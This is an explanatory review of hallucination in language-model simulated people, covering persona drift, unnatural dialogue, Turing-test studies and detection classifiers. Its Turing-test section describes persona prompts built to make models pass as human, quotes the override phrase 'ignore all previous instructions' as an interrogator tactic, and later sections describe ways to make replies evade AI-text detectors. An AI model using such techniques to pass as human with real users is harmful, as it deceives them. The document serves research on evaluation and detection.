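# Hallucination in simulated people built on language models: detectability, inconsistent personas and unnatural dialogue

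## What does hallucination mean for a simulated person?

A simulated person is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next) instructed or further trained to speak and act as a particular person or kind of person. It might play a patient with a cough, a voter, a pupil who struggles with fractions or a customer who wants a refund. Researchers and companies build simulated people because real people are slow and expensive to recruit, while a model can repeat the same conversation a thousand times. "Hallucination" usually means that a model has stated something false, but the term needs a broader meaning here to include the failures particular to simulated people.

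### How simulated people are built and used

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes user simulation as drawing a person's next utterance u from the probability distribution P(u | C, Ψ). C is the conversation so far, and Ψ is the persona, the description that the simulated person should fit. The persona can be empty, in which case the model plays an average user. It can list attributes such as age and interests, or name a public figure whose manner the model knows from its training text. It can also contain one real individual's chats and documents, and a simulated person built from such data is called a digital twin.

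A persona is usually just text at the start of the prompt. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, wrote 44 such prompts to turn OpenAI's GPT-4o into patients for medical students to practise on. One of them lists a cough "that brings up gunk", one to two packs of cigarettes a day for forty years, a father who had a heart attack at 78, and an apartment shared with a husband and a daughter. The prompt then instructs the model to open with the main complaint, mention other symptoms only when they are relevant or the doctor asks, and keep the language conversational. If the source material gave no name or age, the model is instructed to make one up.

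A longer conversation may also call for some kind of memory. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten models in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*. At every turn, they supplied the patient's profile, the ten most recent messages, and a running summary of the patient's symptoms, mood and disclosures so far. The program updated the summary every four questions.

Simulated people have three main uses. A user simulator plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system, usually to test or train that system. For example, a booking assistant can be tested on thousands of simulated difficult customers before it serves real ones. A synthetic sample is a set of simulated survey respondents used to replace or supplement human ones, though whether they can replace human participants is disputed. In a simulated society, many simulated people interact with one another.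 *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists virtual towns, hospitals, cryptocurrency markets and peer review among the examples. Simulated patients for training medical students are slightly different because they talk with a human, but developers build them in the same way.

Errors in a simulated person carry over into anything that relies on it. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated patient with depression who becomes cheerful after a single exchange. A counselling program trained on that patient would learn to expect depression to lift after one kind sentence.

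### From false statements to ill-fitting ones

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucinations in the usual sense as "confident, plausible falsehoods". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to the way models learn. Learning to predict the next word teaches models grammar well, because grammar recurs everywhere, but it makes some errors unavoidable on details that appear only once. Tests that reward accuracy then encourage guesses over answers such as "I don't know".

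This definition doesn't work for a simulated person, which is supposed to make things up. A simulated patient has no body or family, so every sentence about "my cough" or "my husband" is false about the real world. When a simulation's builders tell GPT-4o to invent an age and it answers "fifty-eight", it has done what they wanted.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that hallucination is always relative to a reference world. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would count that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who works on factual questions would not. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify the reference world first, along with a rule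 for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. If the persona is the reference world, a simulated patient who denies the smoking in her profile has hallucinated, even though no real smoker exists.

Their definition covers only claims, so it misses a simulated patient who gets every fact right but talks like a hospital leaflet. Here, hallucination has a wider sense and means output that does not fit the person being simulated, in content or in manner. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, provides some precedent by extending the term to fabricated or misjudged "human-like behaviors". The wider sense is also vaguer. Because it covers both a wrong fact and a stiff sentence, the word conveys little unless the writer also states what the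 output failed to match.

### Three comparisons, three failures

Detectability is a failure against human behaviour in general: people or software can tell the output from a human's.

A simulated person's persona is inconsistent when what it says does not fit its assigned description. Persona consistency is the degree to which a simulated person's words fit both that description and its own earlier statements. Earlier statements count because a detail the model invents early on, such as an age or a brother's name, becomes part of the character. Persona drift is a departure from the persona that grows as the conversation gets longer.

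Unnatural dialogue is a failure against the conversation so far: the reply is one that nobody in that conversation would give.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) divides ordinary hallucinations in a similar way, by whether they conflict with the input, the model's earlier output or known facts.

An invented example shows how the three failures differ. A medical student practises on Ruth, a simulated patient. According to her persona, she is 58, works in a grocery store, smokes a pack a day and has had a cough for three years. When the student asks what brings her in, Ruth answers, "I have been experiencing a persistent productive cough for approximately three years" (detectability). When the student asks whether she smokes, she says, "Nah, never touched them" (inconsistent persona). When the student tells her that the X-ray shows a shadow on her left lung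 that could be cancer, she says, "Okay, sounds good" (unnatural dialogue).

Each reply fails one test and passes the other two. Ruth's account of her cough matches her persona and answers the question, but its wording is unnatural. Her denial sounds entirely human, since many real smokers have said the same to a doctor, and a reader without the persona would see nothing wrong. "Okay, sounds good" is a common phrase and fits Ruth's description, but it is absurd after the sentence before it. The tests therefore need different evidence. Wording has to be compared with a body of human speech, consistency with the persona, and relevance with the transcript. The tests can also overlap. If the persona had described Ruth as plain-spoken, her first answer would have contradicted it too.

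Real simulated patients behave much like Ruth. In a full dialogue that Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues print in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, the doctor lists several possible causes, among them Covid and a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and the patient answers: "That sounds good. Thank you for explaining." The same study has figures on two of the three comparisons. Students who read short dialogues without any hint took the simulated patient for a human in 156 of 230 judgements. Two clinical educators, who checked 1,094 turns against the scripts, found a hallucination in 2.8% of turns on average, or about one in 36. In their sense a hallucination is a departure from the script, for instance a patient who gives both parents a heart attack when the script gives one only to the mother. So a simulator that usually passed for human still got its own patients wrong. (The human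 side of the comparison came from doctors who acted as patients, which probably made the simulator's task easier.)

Some evaluators now score fidelity and human-likeness separately. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), raters give a simulated mental-health patient separate scores from 1 to 5 for fidelity to the case, for sounding like a patient rather than a clinician or an AI assistant, and for disclosing information at a believable pace. Different measures of human-likeness can also rank models differently. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose models matched human writing style more closely than its own specially trained simulator did, but that the simulator was harder to tell from a human.

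*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and too little diversity as the most common problems with simulated patients. A reader can't detect the lack of diversity from a single transcript, because fifty patients may each seem plausible and yet all behave like the same forthcoming person. The comparison with human behaviour therefore has to cover groups as well as individuals.

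### Smallville, 2023

Most of these failures already appeared in the study that made simulated societies famous, *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). It placed 25 characters in a small computer-game town called Smallville and simulated their lives for two game days. The characters ran on gpt3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. Each began as a one-paragraph description, such as that of John Lin, who keeps a pharmacy, loves his family and has known the old couple next door for a few years.

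The new feature was memory, a log that recorded in plain sentences what each character did and observed. To choose what a character should recall, the program scored every entry for recency, relevance to the current situation and importance, which the model rated from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). It then put the top entries into the prompt. Two or three times a day, the model also drew broader conclusions from recent entries, for example that the student Klaus is dedicated to his research, and the program stored these in the log with the characters' plans. When Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the idea of a Valentine's Day party, twelve others heard about it by word of mouth and five of them came.

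To test believability, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers. On a chess-style rating scale, the full system scored 29.89, crowdworkers who wrote answers in character scored 22.95, and a version with no access to the log scored 21.21. The researchers included the crowdworkers as a check of basic competence and did not claim that they showed the best a human could do.

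The characters seldom invented whole events, but they embellished. Isabella knew that her neighbour Sam was running for mayor, and added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". The eighteenth-century Adam Smith wrote that book, not her neighbour, so checking the claim against the town's own records would reveal the error, but checking it against an encyclopedia would not. When the researchers asked characters whether they knew one another, 6 of 453 answers were hallucinations.

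The characters also spoke too formally and agreed too readily. Mei would greet her husband formally, ask politely about his day and end with "It was good talking to you as always." Isabella rarely refused other characters' suggestions for her party, even those that didn't suit her, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said that she was very interested in it. By then, excessive politeness had changed her persona. Park and colleagues suspected that a particular stage in the model's training was the cause.

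### The tools of training and measurement

That stage is instruction tuning. Developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions and be helpful. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned models. These models tend to stay cooperative, polite and thorough when they play someone else, a tendency known here as assistant bias.

Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Prompting does not change the weights. To fine-tune a user simulator, developers take real conversations and, at each user turn, adjust the weights to make the words the user wrote more probable. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares instruction-tuned models prompted to play users with base models fine-tuned to write users' turns.

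Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so it needs no example answers to copy. The result depends on what the score measures. Abdulhai and colleagues reward a simulated person for consistency, but the reward does not measure whether a line sounds human.

Their scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's output. In the simplest set-up, the judge reads the persona and one line of dialogue and returns 1 if the line is consistent with the persona and 0 otherwise. Judges are cheap and can run continuously, but Ni and colleagues warn that their scores can change with the wording of their instructions and the biases of the underlying model. Researchers counter this by having several judges vote and by checking the scores against human ratings.

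A discriminator is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and simulated text to score how likely new text is to be simulated. The usual measure of its success is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that it scores a random simulated item higher than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the discriminator separates the two perfectly.

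Suppose a discriminator rates how likely conversations are to be simulated, giving three simulated ones 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three human ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of one simulated and one human conversation, the simulated one scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the discriminator calls everything above 0.5 simulated, it gets four of the six conversations right, an accuracy of 67%. Both figures describe the same performance, so an AUC from one study is not directly comparable with a percentage correct from another.

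A simulator can match average message length or politeness if its prompt specifies the target. *AutoSim* (2026) points out that a discriminator is a harder test because it can use any regularity that separates simulated users from real ones. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a discriminator using 19 behavioural features relied most on those tied to pacing and communication style, such as how often a user sends very short messages and how much message length varies.

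The same sensitivity can mislead. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that discriminators separated real from simulated conversations perfectly when they saw both sides of the exchange. They could do this because the real and simulated users had talked to different assistants, whose styles differed. The researchers then trained their discriminators on the users' turns alone.

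## Can people or software tell simulated people from real ones?

Software seems to be better than people at telling simulated people from real ones. In the first of the two main experiments on this question, people who chatted with a human and a language model side by side mistook the strongest model for the human almost three times in four. In the second, a fairly simple classifier distinguished language models' replies from people's at least 85% of the time. The experiments used different models and tasks, but a later comparison on shared transcripts suggests that much of the gap comes from whether a person or software is judging.

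### A human, a machine and an interrogator

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass for the person. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the human. Many later versions simplified this to one conversation and one verdict. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game of this kind with over 1.5 million players. They chatted for two minutes and identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games and 60% of games against a bot. Players in such a game have to compare their partner with their memory of how people talk, and a player who always answers "human" will be right in every game against a human.

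Turing's original version avoids both problems because the interrogator chats with a real person and a machine, knowing that exactly one of them is human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had both chats on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which one was with the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

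Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta with two prompts each. In the shorter one, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In the longer one, they also gave it a persona. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) print the Prolific version of the longer prompt in *Inverse Turing Bench*. The persona is a 19-year-old who is nerdy, introverted, fond of video games and not very interested in convincing anyone. Most of the instructions about language are concrete: no full stops at the ends of sentences, no apostrophes, usually fewer than five words, and a little slang such as "fr" and "ngl". The character also knows little about the world and doesn't pretend otherwise. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts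 and seven models, so the results are roughly the best they could get.

Two weaker systems, ELIZA (a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules) and GPT-4o with the short prompt, served as a baseline. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

| Witness | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
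| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate near 50% could mean that the machine is indistinguishable from a person or that the interrogators were clicking at random. ELIZA was included to distinguish between these explanations. Interrogators rejected it in more than three out of four games, so most of them were paying attention. Some of those who judged ELIZA to be the human had a reason. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

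The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the model. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen suggests that models can appear human-like but may be worse at working out how to do so without being told.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games and 205 more Prolific workers, which brought the total to nearly 500 people. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, both with the persona, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time apparently helped people recognize ELIZA as a machine but didn't help them detect GPT-5 or LLaMa.

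### What the interrogators went by

Most interrogators made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included the sort of knowledge and reasoning questions Turing imagined. In 19% the interrogator asked whether the witness was human.

Popular questions, such as those about the weather or human experiences, were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its role. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators in general, so the figures don't prove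 that these tactics work.

The reasons interrogators gave afterwards were mostly about the witness's manner. They cited linguistic style, such as typos, in 27% of verdicts and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many could only say that they had a feeling. Verdicts were most often right when interrogators based them on how a witness handled questions, or on a witness not knowing something that an AI would know. The persona prompt weakens the second cue because it gives the model a character who knows little.

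Neither knowledge of language models, frequent use of chatbots, nor age consistently predicted accuracy. The students did somewhat better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus lunch spots and current slang, but they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### Why 73% is too high

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it half the time, so they did perceive a difference but mislabeled it. Reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified the human in 73% of those games.

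Jones and Bergen explain the result by noting that interrogators have no direct access to human behaviour in general, so they rely on their ideas of how people and AI talk. A model can seem more human than a real person by fitting the first idea more closely or by departing from the second. For example, someone who expects an AI to be courteous, thorough and well punctuated will find a model very convincing when it plays a curt teenager who never uses full stops. The same persona could stop convincing people as their expectations of AI change.

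The researchers still count the result as a pass. They argue that people differ in how human they seem over text, so if two real people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the games through personality alone. The human witnesses might also have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

That is a reasonable defence of the model as a contestant in Turing's game, where the goal is to convince, but a poor one of the model as a simulated person, which should resemble the people it stands in for. The human participants in the first Prolific study averaged 39 years old. GPT-4.5 played a 19-year-old in every game against them, and won most often in this group. A synthetic sample made up of this one character would persuade interrogators one at a time but badly misrepresent Prolific workers.

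### A small blind study from 2026

GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-5 are old models by late 2026. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a more recent human test in *PersonaForge*, which describes a user simulator that plays people who bring work tasks to an AI agent. For each simulated user, a model takes a question that a real person sent to a chatbot and infers who might have asked it. The resulting prompt gives the simulated user an identity, a personality, some human flaws, a message style and private memories to reveal gradually.

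Annotators read 64 transcripts, 16 from each of four sources, and judged whether the user in each was real. They did not know the source of any transcript, and all the transcripts had similar numbers of turns and uniform formatting. The annotators called the user human in 75% of judgements on real sessions, 72% on the full simulator, 66% on a version without some parts of the persona prompt, and 62% on a version that invented the persona before the question.

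Those percentages come from very small samples. They are consistent with 32 judgements per source, which would make the counts 24, 23, 21 and 20, a difference of only four judgements between real people and the worst simulator. With samples of that size, the 72% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The annotators also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. They seem to have had no shared cue and a general inclination to answer "human".

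Lv and colleagues nevertheless credit the flaws and style settings with making the simulator seem real. Their better evidence comes from ratings on five-point scales. The full simulator scored 3.88 for naturalness and 3.59 for human-like imperfection, close to the real users' 4.03 and 3.62, while the reduced version scored between 3.31 and 3.38 on both. A separate experiment with 40 personas and 240 conversations isolated the effect of the flaws, which was small. Deleting the flaws alone significantly changed only one of six measures of behaviour, making the simulated users switch topics more often. Deleting personality, flaws and style settings together changed five. The parts probably overlap, so a simulated user without its flaws still gets some irregularity from its personality and style. Two judgements out of 32 are too few to show whether a reader would notice the missing flaws.

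### A classifier in place of the interrogator

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used no human judges in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, arguing that people miss subtle cues and therefore set a low bar. They collected 20 real replies from each of 250 users of X (formerly Twitter), 492 users of Reddit's politics forum, and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. They then instructed nine language models to answer the same posts in one sentence, in the style of the person who had really replied. The prompt included a persona that GPT-4o had written from 100 of that user's other replies.

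All nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight were small, with four to eight billion parameters (weights), and the ninth, a version of Llama 3.1, had 70 billion. Social scientists often use small models like these because they are cheap.

Pagan and colleagues first measured how easily software could detect the simulated replies. They mixed the replies with an equal number of real messages and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model that is good at sorting text into categories. They tested it on messages held out of its training and ran the whole procedure three times to reduce the effect of chance. Accuracy never fell below 85% for any model on any network, compared with 50% for guessing. The imitations worked best on X.

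The human messages were a random sample of the users' other posts and did not answer the same posts as the simulated replies, so differences in subject matter may explain some of the classifier's success.

The second measure was whether the model said what the person had said. A program converts each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **u** is the embedding of the model's reply and **v** that of the real one, their cosine similarity is

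cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The median ran from about 0.2 on X to about 0.3 on Bluesky. So the typical simulated reply overlapped only modestly with the real one, though the models were at a disadvantage: they didn't have the full conversation that the human had been following.

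### Which cues gave the models away

BERT classifies text without showing which features led to the result, so Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. It used only features that a person can interpret, such as word count, average word length, punctuation, emoji, hashtags, hedging words, sentiment and a toxicity score for hostile language. This makes it possible to measure which features most influenced its predictions.

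For almost every model, toxicity was among the strongest signs of simulated text on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Hashtag and emoji counts also mattered a lot on X, while the number and length of words and a rough measure of vocabulary variety mattered more on Bluesky and Reddit. Hashtags were an especially strong signal for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral on X, and Qwen got the number of emoji wrong on all three networks.

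A third analysis used Empath, a tool that counts words in 194 categories, to compare the subject matter and emotion of model and human writing. Positive emotion, affection and optimism were among the 20 categories that most often separated models from people. On Reddit, all nine models differed significantly from human users in at least 12 of those 20. Pagan and colleagues conclude that models copy the form of online talk more easily than the emotion it expresses.

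Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. The clearest evidence comes from Llama and Mistral, because the experiment included both kinds of model from each family. Pagan and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning gives a model's prose regular patterns. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with the cues, since a model biased towards sounding like an assistant will have difficulty imitating angry posts on a politics forum.

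A base model can match the surface of human writing and still differ from people in topic or mood. Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus were two of the hardest models to detect with BERT, but they were also among those that differed from people in the most Empath categories.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama did about as well at passing for human as the eight-billion one, or slightly worse. This is only one large model from one family, so the result can't support a general rule, and the experiment doesn't show the cause. The cues that gave the models away were matters of tone and habit. A plausible explanation is that extra size mostly improves knowledge and reasoning, and a one-sentence reply to a political post needs little of either.

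### How far a better prompt helps

Pagan and colleagues next tried to close the gap, adding one ingredient at a time and retraining the classifier after each.

Compared with a bare request for a reply, adding a persona description, the standard method, left detection accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. Adding ten examples of the user's own replies lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. Adding relevant earlier posts by the same user, which a program looked up for each new reply, lowered it by another 2 to 10 points. Fine-tuning on the users' messages made several instruction-tuned models harder to detect but some base models easier to detect.

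The persona had surprisingly little effect here, given that one doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test. GPT-4o's personas summarised a user's interests, usual topics and way of communicating, whereas Jones and Bergen's prompt consisted mostly of typing instructions, including how to use apostrophes. Describing who someone is seems to change a model's style much less than giving it an instruction or an example that shows how they write.

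In the last step, each model wrote 20 candidate replies, and a random forest chose the one it rated most likely to be human. This usually lowered the classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points. After all the steps, the classifier was still right 70 to 80% of the time, and no model brought its accuracy down to 50%.

After the improvements, hashtags and emoji were no longer useful clues on X, and average word length became the best clue on all three networks. Toxicity remained a strong clue, and its relative importance rose on X and Reddit. The topics came much closer to human ones, especially on X, where only three of the nine models still differed significantly in any of the leading categories. Differences in positive and negative emotion were the hardest to remove.

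### Sounding human and saying the same thing

As the replies became harder to detect, they became less similar to what the person had actually said. The best prompts lowered the median similarity on every network, for example from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit.

The selection step makes the conflict plainer. Pagan and colleagues chose from the same 20 candidates in a second way, by taking the reply closest in meaning to the real one. This raised similarity a great deal:

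| Median similarity to the real reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best prompt, most human-sounding of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best prompt, closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

However, the replies closest in meaning were often no harder to detect than unselected replies. The two methods picked the same candidate only 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

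The overlap figure suggests that sounding human and matching the person's meaning are almost unrelated within a batch of candidates. Pagan and colleagues describe them as competing goals, but if they competed, the two methods should have agreed less often than chance, and they agreed slightly more often. Even if the two qualities are unrelated, 20 attempts will rarely include a reply that is excellent on both. The figure doesn't show whether some other method could improve them together.

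Choosing the reply closest in meaning requires the real reply, which a working simulation doesn't have, so the bottom row shows what the models can produce rather than what a researcher could obtain. Similarity to a single reply is also a harsh standard, because a person who answered the same post on two different days wouldn't give the same answer both times. The study doesn't report how similar those two answers would be.

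A researcher who wants to know how these users would respond to a policy needs simulated replies that are close in meaning to real ones, because replies that sound exactly right might still be misleading. Researchers can give up some of that similarity if they want a realistic-looking feed for an experiment.

### The same transcripts, different judges

Jones and Bergen tested large models that were given a carefully chosen character and only had to pass as human. Pagan and colleagues tested mostly small models that had to imitate hundreds of particular people. Either difference could explain why the second group was easier to detect. The amount of text should have made that group harder to detect, since the classifier had only one sentence to judge, while an interrogator had a whole conversation.

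Hager and colleagues removed these differences by giving software the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's own five-minute games. They used 557 pairs of conversations, one with a human witness and one with a machine, and asked each program to say which was which. The interrogators, who had the advantage of asking their own questions, had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right in 89%. Two general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were right in 78% and 76% when they simply read the two transcripts.

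The persona accounts for most of what fooled the human judges, and it fooled the language models too:

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

People were again wrong more often than right, judging correctly in only 40% of the persona games, compared with about 60% for Claude Opus 4.6.

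GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona. Hager and colleagues attribute this to its method, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. A persona that avoids apostrophes can hide the content and manner that readers associate with AI without changing those patterns. The method works less well on ELIZA, which GPTZero identified in only 59% of pairs, because ELIZA is not a language model and doesn't write like one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

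GPTZero's 89% is the share of pairs in which it gave the human the higher score, so it is closer to an AUC than to an ordinary accuracy. When GPTZero had to label single conversations from the witness's messages alone, it was right 77% of the time. Pagan and colleagues' classifier reached 70 to 80% on their best imitations, so the two experiments' results differ less than their headline figures do.

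Practice is another part of the explanation. The BERT classifier was trained on thousands of labelled messages. Jones and Bergen's interrogators got no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't learn that their favourite cues were misleading. None of the people in these experiments trained on labelled examples, and they might do better if they did. The language models that judged the transcripts may also have had some practice, because they were newer than the witnesses and, as Hager and colleagues note, their training data could have included the older models' writing. It is unknown how well they would detect text from models of their own generation.

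The choice of judge should therefore depend on the simulation's purpose. If a simulated patient only has to keep a medical student engaged, the student's opinion is the relevant one, and it may not matter whether a detector can identify the patient as simulated. But human judgments can't establish that simulated patients behave like real ones, as the popularity of one invented 19-year-old shows. A trained classifier can establish that some difference exists without showing that it matters, since too many hashtags could reveal a model without changing anything a researcher wants to measure.

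A classifier's failure to tell simulated people from real ones is much weaker evidence than its success. On the transcripts where GPTZero scored 89%, a classifier that counted word frequencies scored 47%, and DetectGPT, an open-source detector, scored 46%. A developer who had tried only those two would have concluded that the machines were indistinguishable from people.

In speech, the ranking is reversed, and people do better than software. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models averaged 45% on the same kind of material, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models labeled nearly every dialogue human.

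## How does a simulated user's conversation differ from a real user's?

Simulated users tend to write more than real ones, be more polite, volunteer information and stay calm when the assistant makes mistakes. They also rarely give up. These habits make them easier to serve, so developers who test AI systems on them can overestimate how well those systems will serve real users.

### Real people on a customer-service test

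The most direct evidence comes from τ-bench, a test for AI agents (language models that can act through software tools). The agent works for an airline or a shop and can look up and change records in a database. A second language model plays the customer from written instructions, for example to return an air purifier. At the end, a program marks the attempt as a success or a failure by checking whether the database is in the expected state.

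In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people from Prolific play the customers instead. The participants followed the same instructions, talked to the same agent (GPT-5.2) and filled in a survey afterwards. Three separate groups each worked through 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customers in those tasks and compared them with the people in four areas.

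| Area | Human customer | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | "Daiki Johnson 80273" | "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." |
| Information pattern | "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah" | "My name is Sarah Johnson", followed at once by her email address, order number and order date |
| Clarification | "Is that even possible?" | "Oh no, maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today!" |
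| Reaction to errors | "Wrong reservation" | "Could you help me identify it?" |

The researchers wrote the two lines about Sarah as an illustration. The other pairs come from transcripts in which a person and GPT-4o had the same task.

Simulated customers differ from real ones in communication style, which covers the length, politeness and variety of their messages. People wrote fewer than three words in 29% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1%. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its turns, while people did so in 15.3%. Simulated users' writing is also too tidy. In *TRACER* (2026), a lack of typos, fillers and other imperfections was among the reasons for 93.8 to 98.8% of the verdicts that Gemini and Doubao models were not human.

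Information pattern means how much a customer reveals and how early. The person with the air purifier gave details only when asked, couldn't identify the order and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three. UserLM-8b, a model trained on real users' messages, averaged 4.8 identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.

The models erred in both directions on clarification, which covers questions, hedging and pushback. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8b did so in only 3% and used phrases such as "definitely" ten times as often as people.

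People and simulators differed most visibly in their reactions to errors when the agent opened the wrong booking. The person bluntly pointed out the mistake twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, asked for help and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip. GPT-4o switched to another request or approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. People also made more accusations than any of the simulators. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) similarly reports that real users wrote more directly and emotionally than simulated ones, particularly about failed service or deliveries.

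Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted these features by matching words and patterns, which is repeatable but crude. Their measure of formality, for example, is the share of turns that contain a long dash. "Ugh" counts as a sign of frustration, so GPT-4o's "Ugh, can't anything go right?" raises its frustration score, although the complaint is about bad luck, not the agent.

### From counts to a single score

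To compare a simulator with people on one feature m, the researchers used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the simulator's average and H is the human average,

Dice(m) = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

A feature scores 100 when the simulator's average equals that of real users. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its rate of very short turns scores about 7. The formula doesn't distinguish too much from too little, so a simulator that hedges twice as often as people scores 66.7, the same as one that hedges half as often. Averaging the feature scores in each area gives D1 to D4, one for each row of the table above.

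Two further scores concern the agent's performance. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers is from its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the N tasks into bands by difficulty and averaged the gaps, weighting each band b by its number of tasks n(b):

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |simulated success rate in b − human success rate in b|.

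The other score, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

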